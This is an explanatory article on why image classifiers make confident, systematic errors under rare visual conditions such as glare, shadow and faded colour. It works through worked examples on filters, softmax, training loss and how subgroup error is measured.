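# Rare Visual Conditions and Systematic Errors in Image Classifiers

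## How an image classifier learns and how its errors are counted

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "candle" or "minivan". Since the early 2010s, most classifiers have been neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs instead of following a programmer's rules. The best of them label about nine in ten photographs correctly on the standard benchmark, yet they can fail on pictures that people find easy. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes an unedited photograph of a candle that a network labelled a jack-o'-lantern with a probability of 99.94%, although the picture contains no pumpkin or carved face.

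The candle comes from ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues chose because ResNet-50, a widely used network, got them wrong. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, labelled only about 2% of them correctly, while ordinary classifiers exceed 90% accuracy on the usual test images of the same classes. The 2% does not estimate accuracy on photographs in general, because the selection was severe. For dragonflies alone, the team cut 81,413 pictures to a shortlist of 1,452 and chose 80 of those by hand. But because the second network also failed on nearly all the photographs, the errors can't be accidents of a single training run. Some errors of this kind are systematic, meaning roughly that they are concentrated in images that share a describable property, such as glare. How training can leave such errors in place depends on what the network computes and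 what the training procedure minimises.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue, and the grid of values for one colour is called a colour channel. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, over these channels. At every position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products.

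Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of a free online textbook, works through a small example. The image is eight pixels wide, with white (1) at the sides and black (0) in the four middle columns, so each row is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The filter has two weights, 1 and −1, so it subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. Its output for each row is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0. Areas of constant colour give 0, the change from white to black gives 1, and the change from black to white gives −1. If the image is turned on its side, the output is zero everywhere, because this filter responds only to vertical edges.

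Image classifiers now learn such filters instead of relying on engineers to design them. In the same chapter's example, training starts from random weights. Each round compares the filter's output with the edge map it should produce and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. After ten rounds the weights are about 1.04 and −0.93, close to the 1 and −1 that a person would have chosen.

A working network has many layers, each with many filters. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford course slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), uses the example of a 32-by-32-pixel colour image and a 5-by-5 filter that spans all three channels. Each position takes 75 multiplications plus one added constant, and the filter fits in 28 by 28 positions, so it yields a 28-by-28 map of responses. Six filters yield six maps. The network then sets negative values to zero, because without a nonlinear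 step like this, two stacked layers could do no more than one. It passes the stack of maps to the next layer, whose filters slide over them as the first filters slid over the pixels.

Each value in a deeper layer depends on a larger patch of the photograph. After two layers of 2-by-2 filters, a single value depends on a patch of nine pixels. In trained networks, the first layer mostly responds to edges at various angles and to pairs of opposing colours, and deeper layers respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

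The network shrinks the maps between some layers by pooling. The common form, max pooling, keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. In the example on the Stanford slides, a block of 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes 6, and a 4-by-4 grid shrinks to 2 by 2. The step has no weights to learn. It makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the object but discards three of every four values.

The last layers combine the remaining maps into one number per class, the class score. Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything, so the network converts them into probabilities with the softmax function. For a class $j$ with score $o_j$, out of $q$ classes,

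$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{\exp(o_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{q} \exp(o_k)}$$

Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* uses example scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to 13.09. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 21%, 69% and 10%, so the classifier outputs "chicken" with a confidence of 69%.

The percentages depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores would not change them. If jack-o'-lantern received a probability of 99.94% in the candle example, no other class had more than 0.06%, so jack-o'-lantern must have scored at least 7.4 higher than candle. The difference between chicken and cat was only 1.2. The list has no entry for "none of these", so the probabilities sum to 100% whatever the picture shows. The formula does not guarantee that answers given at 99.94% are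 right 99.94% of the time. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration, and researchers have to measure it.

### What training minimises

Training starts from random weights and a large collection of labelled photographs. For each one, the procedure computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, from the probability $\hat{y}_y$ that the network gave to the correct class $y$:

$$l = -\log \hat{y}_y$$

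If the picture in the textbook's example shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −log 0.10, or about 2.30. For the candle, the loss would be at least 7.4. The procedure then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. For the chicken picture, this raises the chicken score and lowers the cat and dog scores. The cat score falls about twice as much as the dog score because the classifier assigned the cat about twice the probability.

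Classifiers are trained on cross-entropy instead of the error rate, even though errors are what people care about, because a tiny change in the weights almost never flips a label. The error rate therefore stays flat under such changes and gives the training procedure no direction in which to adjust the weights. Cross-entropy does provide a direction because it falls smoothly as the correct class gains probability.

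What training lowers is the average of this loss over all the training images. Suppose that a share $p$ of them has glare. The average then splits in two:

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,L_{\text{glare}}$$

If 1% of the images have glare, $p$ is 0.01, and the average loss on those images is multiplied by 0.01 in the total. Their influence on the model's weights can be somewhat larger than 1%, because hard images have larger losses. With the textbook's two figures as average losses, 0.37 for ordinary images and 2.30 for glare images, glare would account for 0.023 of a total loss of 0.389, or about 6%, which is still a small share.

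This arithmetic is the core of the usual explanation for failures on unusual photographs. Errors on glare images add little to the training loss because those images have a small weight, but the small weight doesn't itself cause the errors. A network with enough parameters may fit both the glare images and the ordinary ones, and filters it learned from ordinary photographs may work well under glare. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

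### ImageNet and the overall score

A network can come close to memorising its training images, so researchers judge it on test images that were not in its training set. The standard collection for both training and testing is ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents the version that most papers use, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers gathered the pictures from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each one showed the intended object. They did not release the labels of the test images, so papers usually report results on the validation images, of which there are 50 per class.

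Much of ImageNet's fame comes from the 2012 round of its yearly competition, which a convolutional network with 60 million weights won with an error of 16.4%. The runner-up's error was 26.2%. A year later, the vast majority of entrants used convolutional networks. Both percentages are top-5 errors, which count an image as wrong only if none of the program's five guesses matches the label. Russakovsky and colleagues allowed five guesses because each image has only one label, even if it shows several objects. With a single guess, a program that answered "strawberry" for a picture of a strawberry and an apple would be marked wrong if the label was "apple". The stricter top-1 measure counts only the first guess, and "accuracy" below means top-1 accuracy.

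The labels also contain errors. Russakovsky's team checked 1,500 test images and found five mistakes. In a much larger check for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel the validation images of 625 classes, which excluded most of the animal species that only an expert can tell apart. About 38% of the images showed objects from more than one class, and for roughly 14% the original label was not among those the annotators considered correct. The annotators could see suggestions from existing models, which may have influenced their choices. Even so, the best classifiers miss only 10% of the images, so some of their apparent errors must be errors in the labels.

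A single accuracy figure can also hide a large failure. Take a test of 10,000 images, of which 100 have glare, and a classifier that is right on 96% of the ordinary images and 40% of the glare images:

| | Images | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 9,504 | 396 | 96% |
| Glare | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,544 | 456 | 95.44% |

The overall accuracy is only about half a point below the accuracy on ordinary images, so a reader could not tell from it that the classifier fails on most photographs with glare. Overall accuracy also gives a team little reason to fix the problem. Correcting all 60 glare errors would raise it to 96.04%, but so would correcting 60 of the 396 errors on ordinary images, which would raise accuracy on those images from 96% to 96.6%.

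The obvious remedy is to count the glare images separately, but this requires someone to label them, and there must be enough of them to give a reliable figure. With 100 images, the 40% has a margin of error of about ten points either way from chance alone. The problem is worse for individual classes in ImageNet. A condition found in 1% of its validation images would appear in 500 of them, or one image for every two classes.

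The overall score holds only for the mix of images in the test. If the same classifier is used in a camera that faces the low sun, and a fifth of its pictures have glare, its accuracy falls to 84.8%. A difference between the mix of images in training and the mix in use is called a distribution shift. The glare camera is an example of covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but the right label for any given image stays the same. In label shift, the classes become more or less common but each class keeps its appearance. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of diagnosing patients from their symptoms as some diseases become more common and others less common.

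### Detectors, driving systems and newer models

Much of the evidence on glare and shadow comes from detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and label it. A classifier always returns some label, but a detector may return nothing for an object in plain view. Researchers score detectors by recall and precision. Recall is the share of the real objects that the detector found, so it falls when the detector misses a pedestrian in glare. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that were correct, so it falls when the detector labels a shadow as a pedestrian. In the ImageNet competition, a box normally counts as correct if it has the right label and its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together.

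Results for classifiers don't always hold for detectors, or the reverse. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) built detectors on top of several classification networks and ran them on ImageNet-A. The detectors did much better than the classifiers inside them, and the one built on EfficientNet-B7 reached 53.95%. The team argues that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds mislead a classifier, and that finding the object first removes much of the background. That is plausible, but some of the gain may come from the boxes people drew around objects, which detectors learn from and ordinary classifiers never get.

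A driving system differs from an image classifier even more than a detector does. Besides detectors, it contains software that follows objects from one frame to the next, a planner that decides when to brake, and often radar or laser sensors. A car that fails to stop for a truck in low sun may have missed the truck, or it may have detected the truck and responded badly, so a crash report is weaker evidence about the image network than a test of the network alone.

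Convolutional networks are also no longer the leading design. The Stanford slides date their dominance to roughly 2012 to 2020 and put the years since 2021 under the heading "Transformers have taken over". A vision transformer cuts the image into small patches and computes, layer by layer, how much each patch should draw on every other. When used as a classifier, it still ends in class scores and a softmax, and training still minimises an average loss, so the arithmetic of the 1% applies too.

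Large vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text, are now also used to classify images. They are hard to score because a free-text answer may not be on the list of classes. Kisel and colleagues asked one such model, LLaVA-OneVision, to choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It scored 43.4% when they counted every answer outside the list as wrong and 52.7% when they replaced such answers with the nearest class name. When they let it answer freely and matched the answer to a class afterwards, it scored 62.0% on the same images. Dedicated classifiers still did better. EVA-02, a transformer trained for ImageNet, scored 90.1%, compared with 76.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the corrected labels, the scores were 90.0% and 82.4%, so almost half of the gap had come from the original labels. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and technical problems kept its successor, GPT-5, out of the comparison,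 so these numbers are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

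## What makes a visual condition rare and an error systematic

A visual condition is a property of a scene's lighting, recording or arrangement that leaves the correct label unchanged. Low sun, for example, can wash out a photograph of a road sign without changing the speed limit on the sign. Shadow, faded colour and a cluttered background are all conditions for a vehicle classifier. Whether a property counts as a condition depends on the labels. Redness is a condition if the label is "car", but not if the classifier has to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish core features, which belong to the label, from attributes, which can vary without changing it.

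A visual condition can remove the evidence for an image's label without changing the label. For example, if glare has erased the digits on a sign, no classifier can read them. A definition of systematic error must exclude such cases. A definition of rarity must specify which share of the training images is low.

### Three kinds of rarity

A condition has overall rarity if few training images of any class show it. It has within-class rarity if few images of one class show it, however common it is elsewhere. A rare combination consists of parts that are each common but seldom occur together. Cows and beaches are both common in photographs, for example, but cows on beaches are rare. The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which uses cows in unusual settings to introduce a study of wildlife cameras. Classifiers in that study did poorly at camera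 locations missing from their training data.

Waterbirds, a test collection that researchers made by pasting cut-out birds onto landscapes, shows how the kinds differ. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) gives the training counts:

| | Land background | Water background | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| All | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

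Land backgrounds make up 74% of the images, so they are not rare overall, but they make up only 5% of the waterbird images. Waterbirds on land are also a rare combination. If bird and background were unrelated, there would be about 825 such pictures instead of 56. The usual measure of this shortfall is pointwise mutual information, which for a condition $a$ and a class $y$ is

$$\text{PMI}(a, y) = \log \frac{p(a, y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}$$

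It is 0 if the two occur together as often as chance predicts, and negative if less often. For waterbirds on land it is log(56/825), or about −2.7.

If a class rarely appears with a particular condition, as with cows on beaches, that condition is rare within the class. A combination of several conditions, however, can be rare even when none of them is rare within the class on its own. For example, a training set may have plenty of images of orange minivans, of minivans seen from behind and of minivans in snow, but almost none of orange minivans seen from behind in snow.

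Different kinds of rarity can cause errors in different ways. In the Waterbirds training set, 23% of all images show waterbirds, but only 56 of the 3,554 images with land backgrounds do, or 1.6%. A classifier trained on this set could therefore lower its estimate of the chance of a waterbird from 23% to 1.6% based on a land background alone. This adjustment is correct for the training images but badly wrong wherever birds and backgrounds mix freely. If glare appears in 1% of the images of every class, however, it carries no information about the class, so the classifier has no reason to favour any label because of it. If this overall rarity causes errors, it must do so in another way, such as by giving the network too few examples to learn filters that work under glare. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing the data for the final, classifying part of a network helped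 when a condition was tied to a class, but not when it was merely scarce.

Researchers disagree about how much rare combinations matter. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested CLIP, a model that learns from captioned images and classifies a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. They generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with some other thing, and calculated each pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how often the two words shared a caption in CLIP's training data relative to chance. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. Badly generated images of odd pairs are unlikely to explain this gap, because it was still 10 points when Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other things into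 real ImageNet photographs.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They had CLIP models find the photograph that matched a caption. The models did about as well on combinations of objects that had never appeared together in training as on familiar ones, provided each object was frequent by itself. The difference in tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. A caption that names both objects helps the model, whereas the second object in Qu and Xie's test is a distraction. Wiedemer and colleagues also counted a combination as new if its objects had never all appeared together, so a scene with three objects could qualify even if every pair in it was familiar.

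All of these measures depend on how finely one describes the images. Five properties with seven possible values each divide a class into 16,807 subgroups, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class. At that level of detail almost every subgroup is missing from training, so calling a photograph rare explains little unless one names the properties that make it rare. The number of images in a subgroup also matters, not only its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of their training set, which is 56 images, while blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, which is 1,387 images.

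### Excess error on a subgroup

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, define a systematic error by comparing a classifier with the best result that anyone could achieve on the same images:

$$R(z) = R_f(z) - R_B(z)$$

$$R_f(z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y \mid z)}\, L\big(f(\cdot \mid x),\, y\big) \qquad R_B(z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y \mid z)}\, L\big(p(\cdot \mid x, z),\, y\big)$$

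Here $z$ is the description of a subgroup, such as "speed-limit signs in low sun", $x$ is a photograph and $y$ is its correct label. The average over the photographs and labels in the subgroup is written $\mathbb{E}$. The classifier outputs the class probabilities $f(\cdot \mid x)$, and $L$ is the penalty for those probabilities when the correct label is $y$. A perfect classifier would output $p(\cdot \mid x, z)$, the true probabilities of the labels given the photograph. The classifier's risk on the subgroup is $R_f$, the irreducible risk is $R_B$ and the excess is $R$. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, all three are error rates.

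For example, a test set might contain 200 photographs of speed limit signs in low sun, with limits of 30 and 50 equally common. The digits are legible in 180, but glare has clipped them to white in the other 20. A perfect classifier gets the 180 right and has to guess on the 20, so it makes about 10 errors, and $R_B$ is 5%. If the classifier under test makes 50 errors, $R_f$ is 25% and the excess is 20 percentage points.

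A large excess of errors on a subgroup is systematic if a person can describe the subgroup. Metzen and colleagues ensure this by listing the subgroups in advance, as combinations of properties such as colour, viewpoint and weather. They set no fixed threshold for "large". Their formula also doesn't include how common the subgroup is in training, although the paper's title includes the phrase "rare subgroups". This omission is useful here because it leaves open whether rarity causes such errors.

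Nobody knows the true probabilities, so $R_B$ has to come from an assumption or a bound. Metzen and colleagues assume that it is close to zero, and choose subgroups in which the object should be unmistakable. A second classifier can check this assumption, because no classifier's average error can be lower than the irreducible error. In generated pictures of small orange minivans seen from behind in a snowy forest, VGG16, an older convolutional network, labelled 25% as snowplows. ConvNeXt-B, a newer one, did so for only 1%. The unavoidable rate of this confusion was therefore at most about 1%, which leaves VGG16 with an excess of at least 24 percentage points. People looking at the photographs can provide the same kind of bound.

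### Hard cases for the definition

In a subgroup that contains only signs with their digits clipped to white, the classifier is wrong half the time, but so is the best possible classifier. Its excess error is therefore zero, and its high error rate is not systematic.

The result changes if $L$ depends on confidence. On such signs, a perfect classifier gives each limit a probability of 50%, for an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69. A classifier that always gives "30" a probability of 99% makes no more errors, but its average loss is 2.31, about 1.6 higher. The choice of penalty also matters. In their tests, Metzen and colleagues use one minus the probability of the correct class, which would not detect this overconfidence because it averages 0.5 on these signs for both classifiers.

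Rarity does not always produce a systematic error. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained networks to report whether a synthetic picture contained a square. In 50 set-ups, they removed every training picture of certain subgroups, each defined by a combination of features such as colour and texture. The networks did not do significantly worse on the missing subgroups in any of the 50, though these pictures are much simpler than photographs.

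A classifier can also do badly under a common condition. Suppose a camera takes 60% of its pictures at night, and a classifier is wrong on 20% of those and 5% of the daytime pictures. If the night pictures are clear enough for people to label almost perfectly, the excess over the irreducible error at night is close to 20 points. Plumb and colleagues instead compare a subgroup with the rest of the data, which gives a gap of 15 points. *LADDER* (2024) compares it with the average for its class. If all the pictures are of one class, that average is 14% and the gap is only 6 points, because the night pictures raise the average. Both comparisons are easier to compute than the excess over the irreducible error, but under both, the clipped signs would also count as a fault of the classifier.

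Scattered errors are not systematic, however many there are. Plumb and colleagues point out that a random sample of misclassified images has a 100% error rate but need not fit any description. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) shows the difference in a network that predicts gender from photographs of faces. The images with the highest losses were a mix of blurred, badly lit and half-hidden faces. A search for misclassified images that the network represented similarly found more coherent groups, including side views, young children, and shadowed or obscured faces.

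Even a coherent group of images may have high irreducible error. In ImageNet, the same search found pictures of people at work in which it was unclear whether the label referred to the person, the task or another object.

Researchers also have to write down the description of a condition before measuring the error rate, and then measure it on a new sample of images that fit the description. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A search that returns only the other 10% would suggest that the classifier fails on all such pictures.

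### Failures of other kinds

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the pixels that someone computes to make a particular classifier fail, and it is often too small for a person to notice. Glare occurs without an attacker, and a person can describe it and collect more examples. The photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered, although they are called "natural adversarial examples".

Objects of unknown classes cause a different problem. If a classifier has no label for badgers, every answer it gives for a badger is wrong, and there is no correct label $y$ to put into the formula. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of night-time infrared wildlife photographs from Japan, therefore scores the detection of unknown species separately from the classification of known ones.

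Label mistakes in a test set can look like systematic errors if annotators also struggle with glare or shadow. Sorting images by loss tends to bring these mistakes to the top, along with questionable labels. In ImageNet, for example, d'Eon and colleagues found an image of a squirrel holding a slice of pizza that was labelled "pizza". Mistakes in the training labels, by contrast, can be learned by the network. When Plumb and colleagues mislabelled subgroups in the training data instead of removing them, the networks failed on those subgroups every time.

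Artificial corruptions are noise, blur and similar effects that a program adds to existing photographs, as in the ImageNet-C collection. They allow a clean comparison because the object and scene stay the same. But a program that brightens a finished image does not reproduce everything that sunlight does inside a lens, and Metzen and colleagues note that some properties cannot be simulated this way. A classifier's errors on corrupted images are therefore evidence about real conditions only to the extent that the corruptions resemble those conditions.

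### The rarity explanation as an argument

With these terms, the usual explanation for confident failures on unusual photographs can be stated as four premises:

1. The condition is rare in the training images.
2. Errors under the condition exceed the irreducible error.
3. The rarity causes the excess.
4. The classifier's confidence does not fall to match its lower accuracy.

Premises 1 to 3 explain why the classifier is wrong, and premise 4 adds that it is wrong with high confidence. Any one of these premises can be false while the others are true.

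Premise 1 requires counting the training images, overall and within each class. Few such counts exist because annotations of lighting or background usually cover test images, as in ImageNet-X. Qu and Xie used the words in captions instead, which works for objects but probably not for glare, since few people mention it when they describe a picture. Even this is impossible for some models, such as the original CLIP, because OpenAI has not released its training data.

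Establishing premise 2 requires both the error rate on a new sample of photographs that fit the description and a bound on the irreducible error, estimated from people or a better classifier.

Premise 3 is the hardest to establish. Glare is rare, but it also hides detail, so it might cause just as many errors if it were common. To separate the effect of rarity from the effect of lost detail, one has to change how often glare occurs in training and keep everything else the same. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) did something close to this in *Domino*. They built training sets in which a chosen subgroup made up between 1% and 10% of its class, and others in which the subgroup had wrong labels or the class was correlated with another property. But they wanted test cases for a program that finds failures, so they kept a trained network only if its accuracy on the subgroup was at least 10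 points lower than elsewhere. Their collection therefore cannot show how often rarity leads to failure. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports that in the public version of the collection, networks did better on some of the planted subgroups than overall.

The same paper contains a more direct test. A network that classified people in CelebA as blond or not blond was right on only 37.8% of the images in its worst group. Adding randomly chosen photographs to the training set raised this to 42.4%. Adding the same number of photographs from the subgroups with the most errors, which included blond men, raised it to 59.8%. Since the number added was the same, the difference of about 17 points must come from which images were added. The test still does not isolate the effect of overall rarity. Men make up 42% of CelebA but only about 7% of its blond people, according to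 the shares in *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Adding pictures of blond men therefore also weakens the link between blond hair and women, which the network may have been using as a shortcut.

Premise 4 requires comparing confidence with accuracy within the condition, because an overall calibration figure can hide miscalibration there. In the earlier test, 100 of the 10,000 images had glare, and the classifier got 40% of those right. If its average confidence on those 100 were 85%, it would be overconfident by 45 points under glare, but this would add only 0.45 points to the gap between confidence and accuracy on the whole test. Few benchmarks yet vary the lighting and also measure calibration. *SatoyamaCT* does both on the same photographs, which earlier camera-trap benchmarks did not.

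## What glare, shadow, faded colour and clutter do inside a convolutional network

Short formulas can describe how glare, shadow, faded colour and clutter change the numbers that reach a network's filters, and can show which changes destroy evidence and which only weaken it. The difference matters for the rarity explanation because extra training images can help a network learn to use weak evidence but cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

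In most of the examples below, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (the brightest level the camera can record). The edge filter, taken from the textbook example, has weights 1 and −1 and subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour.

### Glare adds light until pixels clip

Glare starts inside the camera, where each surface between air and glass reflects about 4% of the light, or less than 1% with a good coating, and dust and scratches scatter a little more. As Wu, He and colleagues (2020) explain in *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal*, this stray light is normally too faint to see. But the sun is so much brighter than the rest of a scene that a tiny fraction of its light shows up elsewhere in the picture. A lens with five glass elements has ten surfaces, so light can bounce between 45 different pairs of them on its way to the sensor.

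Because light adds up, Wu and colleagues model glare as a layer on top of the clean image. Without their term for random noise, and with the camera's upper limit written out, the formula is

$$I_{\text{glare}} = \min(1,\; I + F)$$

where $I$ is the clean pixel and $F$ is the stray light that lands on it. If $F$ is the same across a small area, it forms an even veil. The table follows an edge between patches of 0.6 and 0.4 as the veil gets stronger:

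| Veil | Left patch | Right patch | Edge filter output | Output on the stored file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

A veil of 0.3 does not change the filter's output, because the subtraction cancels it. Stronger veils weaken the edge by clipping pixels. Under a veil of 0.5, the brighter patch should reach 1.1, but the camera records 1.0, which halves the edge. Under 0.7, both patches clip and the edge disappears. No later layer can recover it, since many different scenes would have produced the same two pixels. When Wu and colleagues trained networks to remove glare, they excluded large clipped areas from the loss and described clipped pixels as generally unrecoverable.

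The last column accounts for how cameras store pictures. The formula applies to amounts of light, but an ordinary photo file stores roughly each amount raised to the power 1/2.2, which spreads out the dark tones and squeezes the bright ones together. A veil moves both patches into the bright range, so the edge weakens even before anything clips. A shorter exposure can prevent clipping, but it also weakens the edge. Under the veil of 0.7, the patches receive 1.1 and 1.3 units of light. To fit both within the limit, the camera has to scale them to about 0.85 and 1.0, which shrinks the edge from 0.2 to about 0.15.

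Some filters average two pixels instead of subtracting one from the other. If a veil adds 0.3 to both pixels, an output of 0.5 rises to 0.8, and the filter passes that increase on to the next layer.

Real glare is also rarely uniform. *Automatic Flare Spot Artifact Detection and Removal in Photographs* (2021) distinguishes veiling glare, a haze that sharply lowers contrast, from halos, "ghosts" and other semi-transparent shapes. Filters respond to the edges of these shapes as they would to the edges of an object. In *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General Purpose Pipeline* (2023), a widely used detector, YOLOv5, labelled one reflection as a car and another as a traffic light, and missed a chair and a motorcycle behind streaks of glare. *FlareX* (2025) shows a detector that labelled bicycles as motorcycles until software removed the glare. These are selected pictures, so they show that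 such errors happen but not how often.

Glare also fades colours. In *Robust Glare Detection*, Esfahani and Wang (2021) used high brightness, low colour saturation and low local contrast as signs of glare. This combination follows from the formula. For example, if a red pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a white veil that adds 0.3 to each value turns them into 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. The pixel's saturation, by a common measure (the gap between the largest and smallest values divided by the largest), drops from 67% to 44%. A classifier may therefore fail on such a photograph because of the colour, the contrast or both.

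### Shadow weakens real edges and adds a false one

A shadow reduces the light in one region of the picture. *Interactive Removal and Ground Truth for Difficult Shadow Scenes* (2016) models it as multiplication:

$$I_{\text{shadow}} = s\,I$$

The factor $s$ is 1 in the lit parts of the picture and between 0 and 1 in the shadow. Suppose that a road with a brightness of 0.8 meets a kerb with a brightness of 0.4, and that a shadow with a factor of 0.25 falls across the kerb and part of the road:

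| | Pixels | Edge filter output |
|---|---|---|
| No shadow | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.4, 0 |
| Shadow on the last four pixels | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0.6, 0, 0.1, 0 |

The response to the kerb falls from 0.4 to 0.1. At the border of the shadow, where the road has no edge, the filter gives 0.6, which is more than the kerb produced in full light. If the border is soft and the brightness falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in three equal steps, the filter gives 0.2 three times instead of 0.6 once. Both effects are weaker in the stored file, because the camera's conversion turns a factor of 0.25 in light into about 0.53.

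Multiplication destroys less information than clipping. The kerb still produces a response of 0.1, which a network with suitable filters could use unless the shadow is so deep that sensor noise hides the difference.

The single factor is a simplification. A shadow blocks the direct light of the sun but only part of the ambient light from the sky and surroundings. *Physics-based Shadow Image Decomposition for Shadow Removal* (2020) therefore links lit and shadowed pixels by a factor and an offset, with separate values for each colour channel. *Shadow Generation for Composite Image in Real-world Scenes* (2021) uses the same relation to add shadows to pictures:

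$$I_{\text{shadow},k} = w_k\,I_k + b_k$$

Here $k$ stands for red, green or blue, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are constant across the fully shaded area. An edge filter cancels the offset $b_k$, so only the factor $w_k$ weakens edges inside the shadow. Because $w_k$ and $b_k$ can differ between channels, a shadow can also change colours. *ShadowHack* (2024) reports that colours in the fully shaded area differ too much from those in the lit area to fit a model that darkens all colours equally.

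Zhou, Berrio and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Evaluation of Semantic Segmentation Robustness for Autonomous Driving*, measured how shadows affect a segmentation network, which labels every pixel instead of the whole image. They drove a small electric vehicle around the University of Sydney campus every week for six months. They located the road surface with a laser scanner, which shadows hardly affect, and scored each image by the share of those road points that the network also labelled as road. Scores clustered towards 100% on a day with almost no shadows, with many above 98%, and near 96% on a day with moderate shadows. On a day with strong shadows, they split into two groups, one above 95% and a smaller one around 84%, where the team usually saw serious labelling mistakes. The low scores came mainly from particular places, such as partly shaded stretches under trees, where the road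 has many shadow borders.

The network's mean score shows little of this. It was 94.2% in a cloudy week and between 90.1% and 93.8% in three weeks with strong shadows. The score also doesn't count pavement that the network mistook for road, which is one kind of error that false edges could cause.

The Sydney results fit the formula and the rarity explanation equally well. The team had adapted the network to the campus with about 200 local images, most of them taken on cloudy days without strong shadows. The days also differed in exposure and in how often the sun shone into the lens, so the comparison does not separate the effects of shadow from other effects of bright weather.

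*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tests how shadow affects traffic-sign classifiers using CURE-TSR, a collection of real and simulated signs that grades shadow and other conditions by severity. All the classifiers were trained on images with no shadow or the mildest level. They did about equally well at the next level, but as the shadows deepened, the ordinary classifiers fell nearly 10 points behind those trained with a learned model of how images vary. Because some classifiers did better on the same images, at least that part of the ordinary classifiers' error was reducible.

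### Faded colour affects only filters that compare colours

When colours fade, each channel moves towards the pixel's grey value:

$$I'_k = g + c\,(I_k - g)$$

The grey value $g$ is a weighted average of red, green and blue, usually with weights of about 30%, 59% and 11%. The factor $c$ is 1 for the original colours and 0 for a grey picture. On a scale from 0 to 255, a red pixel might have values of 200, 80 and 60, which give a grey value of about 114. At one fifth of the original saturation, the values become 131, 107 and 103.

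A filter that subtracts green from red gives 120 on the original pixel and 24 on the faded one, a fifth as much. A filter that computes the grey value gives 114 for both. Fading therefore preserves brightness edges but weakens colour differences. It does the most damage where two areas differ in colour but have the same grey value, such as some red berries among green leaves, because brightness filters cannot detect the boundary between them.

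The effect of faded colour depends on how much a network relies on colour. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) found filters that respond to particular colours in all layers of an early network, VGG-M, with the largest share in the shallow layers. When the test images were grey, the network's error rose from 27.5% to 51.1%.

The losses differ greatly between classes. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports that GoogLeNet, another early network, lost 67 points of precision on prepared dishes, 60 on fruits and 43 on vegetables when the images were grey, but only 3 on wheeled vehicles and none on seats. The training photographs of the barely affected groups showed objects in many colours. Colour does little to identify a car, for example, so there was no reason for training to make the "car" score depend on it.

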